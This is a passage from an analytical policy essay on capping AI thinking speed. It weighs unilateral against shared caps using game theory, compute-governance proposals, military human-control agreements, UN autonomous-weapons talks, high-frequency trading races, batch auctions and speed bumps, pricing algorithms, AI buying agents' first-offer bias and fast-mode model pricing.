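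Evidence from games suggests that a fast layer can help a slow planner keep up, but that the layer usually has to be more capable than a fixed rule. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a road-crossing game, Snake and a cooking game played with a partner, scoring each agent from 0 to 1. A model that planned at length scored 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per game step and 0.05 with 4,000. They then added a quicker model that chose a move at every step and could read the planner's unfinished reasoning. With this help, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 over the same range.

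However, the quick model would break a cap on thinking speed, because it is a general language model that reacts faster than people can follow. Wen and colleagues also tried something closer to a fixed rule, in which the planner wrote a short program that then chose the moves. This helped in the road-crossing game, where a simple algorithm works. In the other two games it did worse than planning the moves directly, because good play depended on searching ahead or guessing the partner's next move, which the planner could not easily put into code.

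Fixed fast rules therefore suit situations that are easy to describe beforehand, but they are weaker against an opponent who learns them. Once a fraudster knows the wholesaler's conditions, he can take over an approved seller's account and list nonexistent pumps at 45% off. The $20,000 limit then matters more than the speed of the rule, because it determines how much the firm can lose before the manager notices.

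### Work that the outside world paces

Many jobs consist largely of waiting for customers, shipments or experiments. Thinking faster does not shorten these waits, and Amdahl's formula gives the advantage that a faster rival keeps. If the capped party spends a share *w* of a job waiting on the outside world, a rival that thinks 50 times faster finishes the job 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/50) times as fast.

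If a job takes the slower system ten days and half of that is waiting, a rival that thinks 50 times faster needs five days of waiting and a tenth of a day of thinking. It finishes in 5.1 days, which is 49% sooner. If 90% of the job is waiting, the rival needs 9.02 days and saves just under 10%.

Drug development is a more extreme case. Luuk (2026) points out in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that making a candidate drug takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months and clinical trials take years. Running many trials at once does not make any one of them finish sooner. Suppose a trial lasts three years and a fast AI then needs one day to analyse the results. An AI 50 times slower would need 50 days, which would make the whole project less than 5% longer.

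Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, also simulated what happens when people deliberately add waiting time. An agent searches a pool of mostly useless hypotheses for useful ones, and it can test some only after confirming others. Every test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. Intelligence is the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, and it is 10% for the "regular" agent and 90% for the "superintelligent" one.

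In the digital version, an ordinary test takes one unit of time. Luuk then added a mandatory authorisation delay to ten hypotheses on which many others depended, so that testing each of these took 20 units. The average times to finish were:

| Agent | No delays | With delays | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 90.3 | 146 | 1.6 times |
| Superintelligent | 10.5 | 51.5 | 4.9 times |

The delays add 41 units to the more capable agent's time and about 56 to the regular agent's. They still slow the more capable agent far more in proportion, because it wastes so little time otherwise, and they reduce its lead over the regular agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

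Luuk applies the same delays to both agents, which is closer to a shared cap than to a unilateral one. To see the effect of a unilateral cap, readers can compare the table's time for an agent with delays to its time for a rival without them. The superintelligent agent with delays takes 51.5 units, which still beats the regular agent's 90.3 without them. But it takes almost five times as long as an equally capable agent without delays. So a party could wait for authorisation and stay ahead if its system were much better than its rival's, but it would fall behind if the two were equal.

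Luuk did not set out to test this comparison. The simulation leaves out competitive races, and it varies how well agents choose rather than how fast they think. Luuk also expects commercial pressure to wear down approval steps that cause delay.

In the physical version, each ordinary test takes 100 units, and even an agent that always chooses the best hypothesis needs 902 units to finish. Luuk therefore recommends keeping physical steps in dangerous actions, such as keys that people must turn. The protection is weakest for actions carried out entirely on computers, such as financial transfers or changes to a cloud service, because tests there can run at machine speed.

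A small delay can still be decisive when the first to finish takes everything, because any consistent lead is then enough to win, however long the whole job takes. The slower AI in the drug example lengthens the project by less than 5%, but it finishes 49 days later, and a competitor could file a patent in that time. The surplus pumps also go to whoever is first.

How much this matters depends on whether the loser gets another chance. The wholesaler can miss every surplus sale and still make a living from customers who order the same parts each month. A firm whose whole business is being first to buy surplus stock has no such income.

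## The case that a cap must bind everyone

If both wholesalers have to get a manager's signature on every order, the surplus pumps are still for sale at twenty past nine, and neither firm loses them to the other by being careful. A shared cap, which binds all relevant parties, removes the disadvantage of being slower than a rival. Slower work still has other drawbacks, such as the managers' time it takes and the bargains that expire before anyone reads about them.

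The two-party game above left out the loss from slower work, since it gave each party 0 when both capped. If each party loses *c* by working more slowly, a shared cap gives each −*c*, while having no caps gives each −2*h*. Both therefore gain from a shared cap whenever *c* is less than 2*h*. The gain from being ahead (*g*) and the loss from being behind (*l*) do not affect this comparison. With *h* = 3, both gain from a shared cap even if *c* is 5, although in the prisoner's dilemma neither would keep a cap alone even if *c* were 0.

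Some of the harm from a cap would fall on people who aren't competing. Aguirre concedes that his plan would delay cures for diseases, and he considers this a real drawback. His plan would hold back more capable systems, but running existing ones slowly would also delay useful work.

### Aguirre's scheme

Aguirre has the most detailed plan for a shared limit, although his ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s restricts throughput and not the speed of any one copy. For each output of an AI system, the operator first counts every computation that could have changed it, including the training of the model and the work of any other model that fed into it. If a planning agent sends its draft to five checking agents and then revises it, the work of all six counts towards the result, so a firm can't get under the ceiling by splitting one system into several. The count stops where a person has significantly changed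 the input, so a firm that puts people between its models could do more computation without exceeding the ceiling.

The duty to report, which starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, would also apply to any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Good-faith quarterly estimates would be enough at first, but later each output would need a cryptographic certificate of the computation used to produce it. Total computation would be capped at 10²⁷ FLOP, in addition to the cap on FLOP/s.

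Enforcement relies on the small number of companies that make AI chips. ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the vast majority, and a few firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design the chips. Under the plan, a cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would stop working unless it regularly received permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips.

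Aguirre thinks people can generally get around a local ban on developing a technology by moving elsewhere. Running a finished model abroad is even easier, because a company can rent computers there and a message crosses an ocean in about a tenth of a second. His limits apply where the computers are, so companies could avoid them this way. A country could instead apply a speed cap to acts within its borders, such as every order a local supplier accepts, wherever the buyer's agent runs. Stock exchanges set speed rules for their own traders in a similar way.

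He still wants one country to begin. In an appendix, he describes steps that start with the US government asking companies to stop any new training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would cover all companies, including foreign ones, that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The government would urge other countries to do the same and tell them that it might lift the pause if they refused. Within about a year, it would set up a register of large training runs and require chip makers to add the hardware controls.

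The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on high-end hardware, and those that joined could get technical help. In the last stage, the agency and its members would agree on limits with legal force in each member country, and the agency could later raise or lower them.

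The opening pause covers only training, so in this sequence no country has to slow its running systems before the others join the talks. The pause is also conditional, which makes it more like an opening offer than a unilateral cap. A country would probably give up less by making a similar offer to limit running speed, because it could return its models to full speed as soon as the talks failed, though it might lose customers or suffer an attack in the meantime.

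Any fixed ceiling on computation will also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for AI in general, the same ceiling would allow about 98 times as much work after five years. Regulators would have to lower it to roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, today's reporting threshold, to keep the original restriction. A cap on tokens per second or orders per hour would not weaken in this way, though each token or order might do more.

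### A draft treaty that leaves running speed alone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, but it would not limit how fast existing systems run. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Running existing models would usually be allowed.

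Under this agreement, both wholesalers could let their agents buy pumps as fast as they liked. Scher and colleagues do not limit how fast models run because they hope to stop development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. They write that once such a model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training, and that those controls "would require more invasive measures".

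The 16-chip limit gives an idea of how much more invasive enforcement would be. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. But on the earlier assumptions about a 100-billion-parameter model, 16 H100s could in theory produce 80,000 tokens per second. At a tenth of that output, they could still run over a hundred agents at 70 tokens per second each, about twenty times the pace of speech. These chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a medium-sized company could afford them. To enforce a cap at human pace, inspectors would have to look in many more places than they would just to prevent superintelligence.

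### Rules that keep a person in one decision

Governments have made more progress, though not much, with narrower rules that require a person to take part in a particular decision. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, but BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether any action would follow.

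The statement works like a mandatory delay that lasts until a person decides. It sets no minimum time for the decision and does not limit the speed of the systems that advise the person.

It was also probably an easy promise to make. A government whose weapons would survive a first strike gains little by launching a few minutes sooner, while a mistaken launch would be a disaster for both countries. In the game, *h* is then larger than both *g* and *l*, so each side would keep a person in charge even if the other did not. The statement is therefore only weak evidence that rivals can agree to be slow where speed would help them win.

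Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in an interview the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A gun that shoots down a drone by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

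No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). The Chinese state news agency reported a vaguer remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

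### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The widest attempt at a shared rule concerns weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further human approval. Countries discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. The treaty's 2021 review conference failed to agree on limits because Russia, the United States and others opposed them, and it sent the subject back to a group of experts (Stern, *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*).

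The experts finished another three years of work on 5 September 2026. Their report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened it, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). By then 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, but the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding document.

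On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution urging states to negotiate rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China, one of nine states that abstained, says it would support a binding treaty when conditions are ripe, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

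Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* reports that the committee voted 164 to 5, with eight abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The totals have hardly changed since, but the 2023 resolution mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' opinions, so many governments have now supported a stronger request.

The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries tried and failed to start negotiations on a set of rules, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to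 UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, and the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

The countries that would give up the most are the least willing to accept a binding rule. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) compares them to nuclear powers in their reluctance. Even a binding requirement of human control might not slow a weapon much, since an operator who approves a new target every few seconds could arguably satisfy it. A rule meant to protect time for judgment would also need to specify how much time the operator must have.

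### Outsiders, incumbents and lost defences

The most common objection to any shared limit is that whoever stays out will gain. Scher and colleagues accept this. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. They propose export controls and sanctions against outsiders, and as a last resort their coalition could disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

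These estimates are about developing new models. A coalition that caps running speed would have no such grace period, because outsiders can already run today's models at full speed on chips they own. Export controls would limit how many more fast agents they could run, but would not slow the ones they have.

A shared cap could also protect the companies and countries that are already ahead. If every wholesaler must employ a reviewer at $80,000 a year to check its orders, one with 100,000 orders a year pays 80 cents an order and one with 2,000 pays $40. A regulator could reduce this burden by exempting small orders. But a shared cap would also help new firms, because they would no longer lose sales to rivals that can afford faster hardware. Aguirre's ceiling mostly restrains the largest companies, since only they have close to 100,000 H100s.

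But Aguirre's scheme gives a lot of power to whoever grants permission to use the chips. He admits that within a country it "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", but considers this much safer than nationalising the most powerful AI. He also suggests dividing the power among several governors, so that none could switch a cluster on or off alone.

Scher and colleagues have a similar problem, because their coalition starts with an executive council of two members, the United States and China. They respond to the worry that their plan helps authoritarian governments by arguing that without it, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. That answer is reasonable if you expect superintelligence soon, but it is a much weaker defence of a speed cap on ordinary business software.

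The objection that a cap would slow useful defensive work is harder to answer. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues doubt that we can rely on defence, because attackers may get powerful tools first, even if defenders can eventually secure every important system. This is a good reason to slow everyone down, but criminals will not sign an agreement, and a cap that slowed only the defenders would make things worse.

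The parties could exempt defence from the cap, or at least fast, fixed rules such as blocking a known kind of attack. Exempting more than such rules would be risky, because an agent that searches its owner's software for flaws can search a rival's in the same way, and a government could call almost any fast military system defensive.

### How many have to join

A coalition can leave some rivals out if its members rarely have to compete with them. Let *q* be the share of a member's contests that are against uncapped outsiders. The game then gives a simple condition, which is that a member does best to keep its cap when

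*h* > *q* × *l* + (1 − *q*) × *g*.

The table uses the assurance game from earlier, with *g* = 2, *l* = 10 and *h* = 3, and again ignores the drawbacks of slower work. It shows one member's payoff for keeping the cap and for being the only one to leave the coalition.

| Share of contests against outsiders | Member keeps the cap | Member leaves, others stay | No coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1 | −6 |
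| 10% | −1.3 | −1.5 | −6 |
| 30% | −3.9 | −2.5 | −6 |
| 50% | −6.5 | −3.5 | −6 |

When outsiders take part in fewer than 12.5% of contests, each member wants to stay if the others do. Between 12.5% and about 46%, the members are better off with the coalition than without it, but each is tempted to leave. At 30%, a penalty for leaving would have to exceed 1.4 to keep a member in. Above about 46%, the coalition is not worth having. In the prisoner's dilemma, where *g* is 10, the coalition needs a penalty even with no outsiders, because each member is tempted to leave.

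In commerce, the members can reduce *q* themselves. If one large market accepts orders only from capped agents, foreign firms that want to buy or sell there have to slow down too, so the cap may work even if only one government backs it. Network defenders cannot do this because attackers choose which networks to attack, and an army cannot exclude an uncapped enemy either.

Aguirre's scheme depends more on control of the chip supply than on the number of members. A few countries that make the chips and the machines that produce them could restrict everyone else's future supply. The 163 states that voted for the UN resolution could not do this without them. But the chip-making countries could not slow the agents that already run on older chips.

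The consensus rule in Geneva shows the disadvantage of requiring everyone to join, because the least willing state decides how strong any agreement is. After the 2021 failure, campaigners suggested that willing states agree among themselves and put pressure on the rest, an approach that Stern said had largely worked for anti-personnel landmines. Some observers and former military officials made a similar suggestion in 2026. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less acceptable even in countries that had not signed it. But an army can usually replace landmines with other weapons and patrols, whereas an army that waits for human approval may have no way to make up the lost seconds if its enemy does not wait. The landmine treaty is therefore a better model for weapons whose speed matters little than for weapons that armies buy for their speed.

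## Commerce: what slower traders, sellers and agents lose

How much a company loses by being slower than its rivals (*l* in the game above) varies widely between markets. It is easiest to measure in share trading, because exchanges time every message and traders have competed for years over time differences too short for a person to notice.

### Racing to trade at an old price

Latency is the delay before a message arrives or a system reacts. In latency arbitrage, a fast trader profits from a price that someone else has not yet had time to change. Suppose a market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell a share, is offering 1,000 shares at $10.01. The price of a closely related asset then jumps, and traders can tell that the share is now worth $10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while other traders send orders to buy them at $10.01. The exchange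 handles these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains $40 at the market maker's expense.

If nine buyers are exactly as fast as the market maker, its cancellation will arrive before their orders only one time in ten. If the market maker is even slightly slower than they are, its cancellation will always arrive too late. It covers these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so everyone who trades with it pays a little more.

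*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames the race for speed on the design of the market. Prices that move together on a human timescale don't do so over a few milliseconds, so every jump in one price briefly leaves an outdated price on offer elsewhere. A trader with a faster connection can profit from this without better information. Firms are therefore caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm pays for faster equipment and none ends up ahead.

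A normal record of trades shows only the winners of these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) therefore uses the London Stock Exchange's record of messages, which includes orders and cancellations that arrived too late. The data contain 2.2 billion messages for the roughly 350 shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

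Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies, or roughly 500 in a London trading day. A race most often lasted between 5 and 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about 20% of all trading volume.

The amounts at stake in each race are small. Aquilina and colleagues put the average at about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change. They estimate that the races act like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on all trading, or $50 on a trade of $1 million. For shares alone, this adds up to about $5 billion a year worldwide. Ending these races would cut investors' cost of trading without delay by an estimated 17%.

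So being slow costs a pension fund very little. It can take a day to decide on a purchase, pay its $50 per million and carry on like this for decades. But a market maker that is a thousandth of a second late will lose almost every race it enters. Six firms account for over 80% of the wins and over 80% of the losses, so even the losers are mostly very fast. Slower firms seem to have given up on these trades.

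Faster AI would not help slower traders much. At 71 tokens per second, GPT-6 Astra takes 14 milliseconds to write one token, long enough for more than a thousand typical races to take place one after another. The firms that win use fast, fixed rules. A trading firm could therefore cap its reasoning models and lose nothing in these races, provided the cap exempted such rules.

The contest for the half-price pumps is a slower race of the same kind, and an AI agent could win it. There is one bargain, everyone can recognise it, and the seller serves whoever comes first.

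### Auctions at fixed times

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then carry them out together at the one price where supply meets demand. Chicago Booth, the business school where Budish works, points out that most exchanges already open the trading day with an auction of this kind.

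In the example above, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer before the auction. If it didn't, several buyers who knew the share was worth $10.05 would bid the price up close to that, so being first would no longer win the $40.

A small lead still helps when news arrives so close to the auction that only the fastest trader can react in time. If that trader is ahead by *d* and the auctions are *T* apart, this happens in a share *d*/*T* of cases, which is one in 20,000 for a lead of 5 microseconds and an auction every tenth of a second. Markets Media's *Batch Auctions Combat HFT* ("HFT" is high-frequency trading) reported Budish's argument that batching resolves the prisoner's dilemma and gives the savings to investors. The article also mentions Turquoise, a London Stock Exchange platform that held auctions at random moments, which made it harder for aggressive traders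 to target.

These auctions remove most of the reward for being slightly faster, but a tenth of a second is too short for a person to decide anything, so they would not help a company whose agent waits for a manager. To help, they would have to be much further apart. If suppliers of surplus pumps held one auction an hour, a rival with a twenty-minute lead would still have the bargain to itself whenever a listing appeared in the last twenty minutes before an auction, which is a third of the time. With one auction per eight-hour working day, this would fall to about 4%.

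The longer interval needed for human review has an obvious drawback for a buyer whose pump has just broken and who can't wait until five o'clock. Stock traders, by contrast, would hardly notice a wait of a tenth of a second, so they can have the benefits with almost no drawback.

### A stock exchange with a speed bump

IEX, a US stock exchange that opened in 2016, instead makes incoming orders wait 350 microseconds, a delay known in the industry as a speed bump. The delay keeps orders in sequence, so if one trader's order reaches the speed bump 5 microseconds before another's, it also leaves 5 microseconds earlier.

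Importantly, the exchange's own computer does not have to wait. IEX has now built an options exchange on the same principle. An option is a contract to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed today, so its value changes whenever the share's price does. One jump in a share's price can make a market maker's prices for hundreds of options out of date at once. PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves IEX Rules for New Options Trading Platform Launch* (2025) describes a 350-microsecond hardware delay on all incoming orders and price quotes, and an optional tool called the Options Risk Parameter.

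IEX explains that the tool compares an option's best price on other exchanges with the price of the underlying share. If the two are far enough out of line, the option's price is probably about to change. The tool then cancels the market maker's quote or moves it to a safer price, as the market maker chose beforehand. It follows a fixed formula that IEX publishes in its rules.

Suppose a share jumps at time zero and a fast trader's order for an underpriced option reaches IEX after 50 microseconds. The speed bump keeps the order out of the market until 400 microseconds. If the formula detects the problem at 200 microseconds, it removes the old price before the order gets in. The formula does this for the market maker because the speed bump would also delay the market maker's own cancellation.

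This is a fixed fast rule protected by a mandatory delay, and a company with a slow AI could copy the idea. The cautious wholesaler could hold each incoming order for a minute while a simple program checked whether its price list was out of date. But its customers would have to wait, and some might prefer a supplier that confirms immediately.

Traders can avoid IEX just as easily, but enough of them use it to keep it in business. Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange* put its share of US share trading at more than 2.5% in May 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was above 4%, according to OCC (2026), the company that clears US options trades. That is respectable after ten years, but the vast majority of trading still happens elsewhere, and features of IEX other than its delay may explain its growth. NYSE American, another US exchange, tried a similar delay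 and later dropped it.

The options exchange opened later than IEX had planned. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, approved its rules on 18 September 2025. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the approval in court, arguing that the problem the exchange addressed did not exist. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026 because there was substantial evidence that latency arbitrage harms the options market, according to Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). Trading began on 2 October 2026, and IEX planned to add options in six stages during that month. The exchange's built-in delay is meant to lead market makers to offer better prices, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

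### One trader's delay and everyone's delay

A market maker that added 350 microseconds to its own cancellations on an ordinary exchange would lose money. The delay is at least 35 times as long as a typical race between traders, so whenever the market moved, others would trade at its old prices before it could cancel them. The same delay protects it on IEX because IEX delays those traders too.

An investor who slows down alone risks much less. If a fund waits twenty minutes for a manager to approve a purchase, the price is about as likely to fall in that time as to rise. The fund loses money from the wait mainly when it is acting on news others have also seen.

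IEX's speed bump is a shared cap for traders, since nobody who trades there can avoid it. But IEX adopted it unilaterally and competes with exchanges that have no delay. IEX can last because the speed bump attracts the traders it protects. A company that caps its own AI could similarly do more of its business where speed matters less. The cautious wholesaler, for example, could look for suppliers that take sealed bids until noon. Those suppliers might welcome its business, since they would get a better price for their surplus pumps than by selling to whoever clicks first.

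Too few such markets may appear, because the people who run a market may profit from the race. In a talk summarised by a16z crypto, an investment firm, Budish explained that modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed, not from trading fees. Budish, Lee and Shim have analysed how this affects an exchange's incentive to adopt batch auctions. Suppose an exchange earns $100 million a year by selling fast data and space for traders' computers beside its own. If it switches to batch auctions, traders have much less reason to buy either. The exchange may win some trading from its competitors at first, but they can copy the new design, leaving it with its old share of the market and without most of the $100 million.

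So no established exchange wants to switch first, even if investors would be better off, and a regulator might have to make them all switch together. A new exchange has less to lose, which may be why a newcomer introduced the speed bump.

### Slower online sellers

Online shops also differ in how fast they react, but the slower ones need not do badly. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices from five major online retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, which differed between companies. The faster ones appeared to use automated rules that set prices in response to rivals' prices. Retailers often run such rules once a day or once an hour, according to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*.

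Brown and MacKay depart from economists' usual assumption that competing sellers set their prices at the same time. In their model, sellers can differ in how often they change prices, and each chooses a rule for responding to the others. In the simplest case, one seller fixes its price for a week and the other can respond within the hour. The slower seller knows that its rival will answer any price cut before the cut has won many customers, so it has less reason to make one. The faster seller can then also charge a bit more and still be cheaper.

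An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Two wholesalers sell similar pumps, and each one's weekly sales are

100 − 3 × (own markup in dollars) + 2 × (rival's markup in dollars).

If its rival's markup is *m*, a seller earns most with a markup of (100 + 2*m*)/6. If both set prices at the same time, each ends up with a markup of $25. If one is slower, it can work out how the faster one will respond and use that to choose its own markup.

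| | Markup | Pumps sold per week | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller, if both set prices together | $25.00 | 75 | $1,875 |
| Slower seller | $28.57 | 67 | $1,905 |
| Faster seller | $26.19 | 79 | $2,058 |

The slower seller's share of sales falls from 50% to 46%, but the seller earns $30 a week more than it would if both had the same speed. The faster seller earns $183 a week more. If the slower seller caught up, both would earn $1,875 a week again, so it would lose the extra $30. It would gain only by becoming the faster of the two.

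In the earlier game, this means *l* is slightly below zero while *g* is positive. A seller that has capped its pricing system has no reason to lift the cap just because its rival runs faster. Customers lose, because both sellers' markups go up. Brown and MacKay conclude that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when sellers compete without any agreement between them.

This result depends on some customers preferring each seller's pumps. If the pumps were identical and every buyer compared prices, the faster seller could undercut the slower one by a cent and take all the orders. The example also assumes that nothing else changes during the week. If the manufacturer raised its price on Tuesday, the slower wholesaler might sell at a loss until Sunday, like a market maker with an old quote. The wholesaler could limit this risk with a fixed rule that withdraws a price whenever the cost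 rises above it.

Sellers can also buy speed. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe a service that responds to competitors' prices within 90 seconds for $249 a month, or every hour for $79. Being 40 times as fast costs an extra $170 a month, which is trivial for a seller of any size, so if the hourly plan has many customers, they presumably gain little from being faster. MacKay and Brown point out that sellers can differ in speed even when they use the same provider, and that this softens price competition.

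### Buying agents that take the first offer

Speed could become much more valuable once AI agents do the buying. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which assistant agents shop for customers and other agents answer for businesses. The assistant agents showed a fairly modest preference for businesses near the top of the search results, which the study tested with three identical businesses in different positions. They showed a very strong preference for whichever business sent its proposal first.

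Businesses that responded first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Every model in the study favoured the first proposal to some degree, and in many cases the assistants chose the second or third only 0–7% of the time. The researchers think the assistants accepted the first offer that was good enough without really comparing it with others. They warn that businesses in such a market could end up competing on response time, while price and quality hardly matter.

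This is the worst result for a speed-capped seller in the commerce evidence. It resembles the race to trade at an outdated price, but it applies to ordinary purchases, where no single bargain is at stake. A seller could offer the best pump at the lowest price and still lose the sale by answering a few seconds late.

However, the bias comes from the buyers' agents, and buyers have good reason to get rid of it. Suppose three suppliers each quote a price drawn uniformly at random between $80 and $120. A buyer who accepts the first quote pays $100 on average, while one who waits for all three and takes the lowest pays $90 on average. An assistant could do this by collecting offers for a fixed time before choosing, which would work like a small batch auction. Unlike a stock exchange, the buyer has no income from the race to protect, and the buyer can make the change without anyone else's agreement.

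How long buyers waited for quotes would determine which capped sellers could compete. An agent that writes at the pace of speech needs about two minutes for a 300-word quote, so it would be in time if buyers waited five minutes. A seller whose manager takes twenty minutes to approve each quote would be too late.

The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, checks for the first-proposal effect before measuring preferences, because a model that takes whatever comes first has none to measure. The need for this check in September 2026 suggests that researchers did not assume the effect had disappeared. It is also unclear how real customers will set up their assistants. Someone ordering a taxi may well want the first acceptable offer.

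### What customers pay for a faster model

The price of a faster AI model gives a rough idea of what customers think speed is worth. Anthropic's fast mode runs its Claude models at up to 2.5 times the standard speed with no change in quality, according to the company's *Fast mode*. In November 2026 it cost twice the standard rates listed in Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2* for the company's two newest large models. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February, it charged up to six times the standard price for the same increase in speed, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported.

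| Model and mode | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, standard (February 2026) | $5 | $25 |
| Opus 4.6, fast (February 2026) | $30 | $150 |
| Opus 5.5, work that can wait | $2 | $10 |
| Opus 5.5, standard | $4 | $20 |
| Opus 5.5, fast | $8 | $40 |
| Fable 5.2, standard | $8 | $40 |
| Fable 5.2, fast | $16 | $80 |

The price of the faster mode may have fallen from six times the standard price to two because speed became cheaper to provide, or because Anthropic wanted more people to use it, so the fall does not show that customers care less about speed. The price also does not show how many customers buy it. Those who pay double must think the speed is worth at least that much, and those who stay with the standard mode presumably do not.

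Anthropic illustrates its prices with an hour-long coding session on Claude Opus 5, in which the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The tokens cost about 63 cents at the standard rate and $1.25 in fast mode. Writing them takes 4.7 minutes at 53 tokens per second and 1.9 minutes at 2.5 times that speed. The customer pays an extra 63 cents to save about 2.8 minutes, or roughly $13 per hour saved. That is good value for a company whose programmer is waiting for the answer, but the faster mode shortens the session by less than 5%, since the model spends most of the hour on other things, such as running programs. The session is a made-up example, and real ones may be quite different.

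Anthropic recommends fast mode for tight deadlines and for work where a person is waiting, such as debugging a program with the model. It recommends standard mode for long tasks that an agent does alone, because speed matters less there. Overseers most need time to follow and stop the agent during these long tasks. A speed cap may therefore do the most harm to people who are already watching the model as it works.

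The surcharge measures the value of going faster than the standard speed, so it is a poor guide to what a cap at human pace would cost. At the pace of speech, writing 15,000 tokens would take 76 minutes instead of 4.7. If a programmer whose time costs $50 an hour had to wait, the extra 71 minutes would cost the company about $59, for a job that uses 63 cents' worth of tokens. A company would be unlikely to accept that if a competitor's programmers could use an uncapped model.

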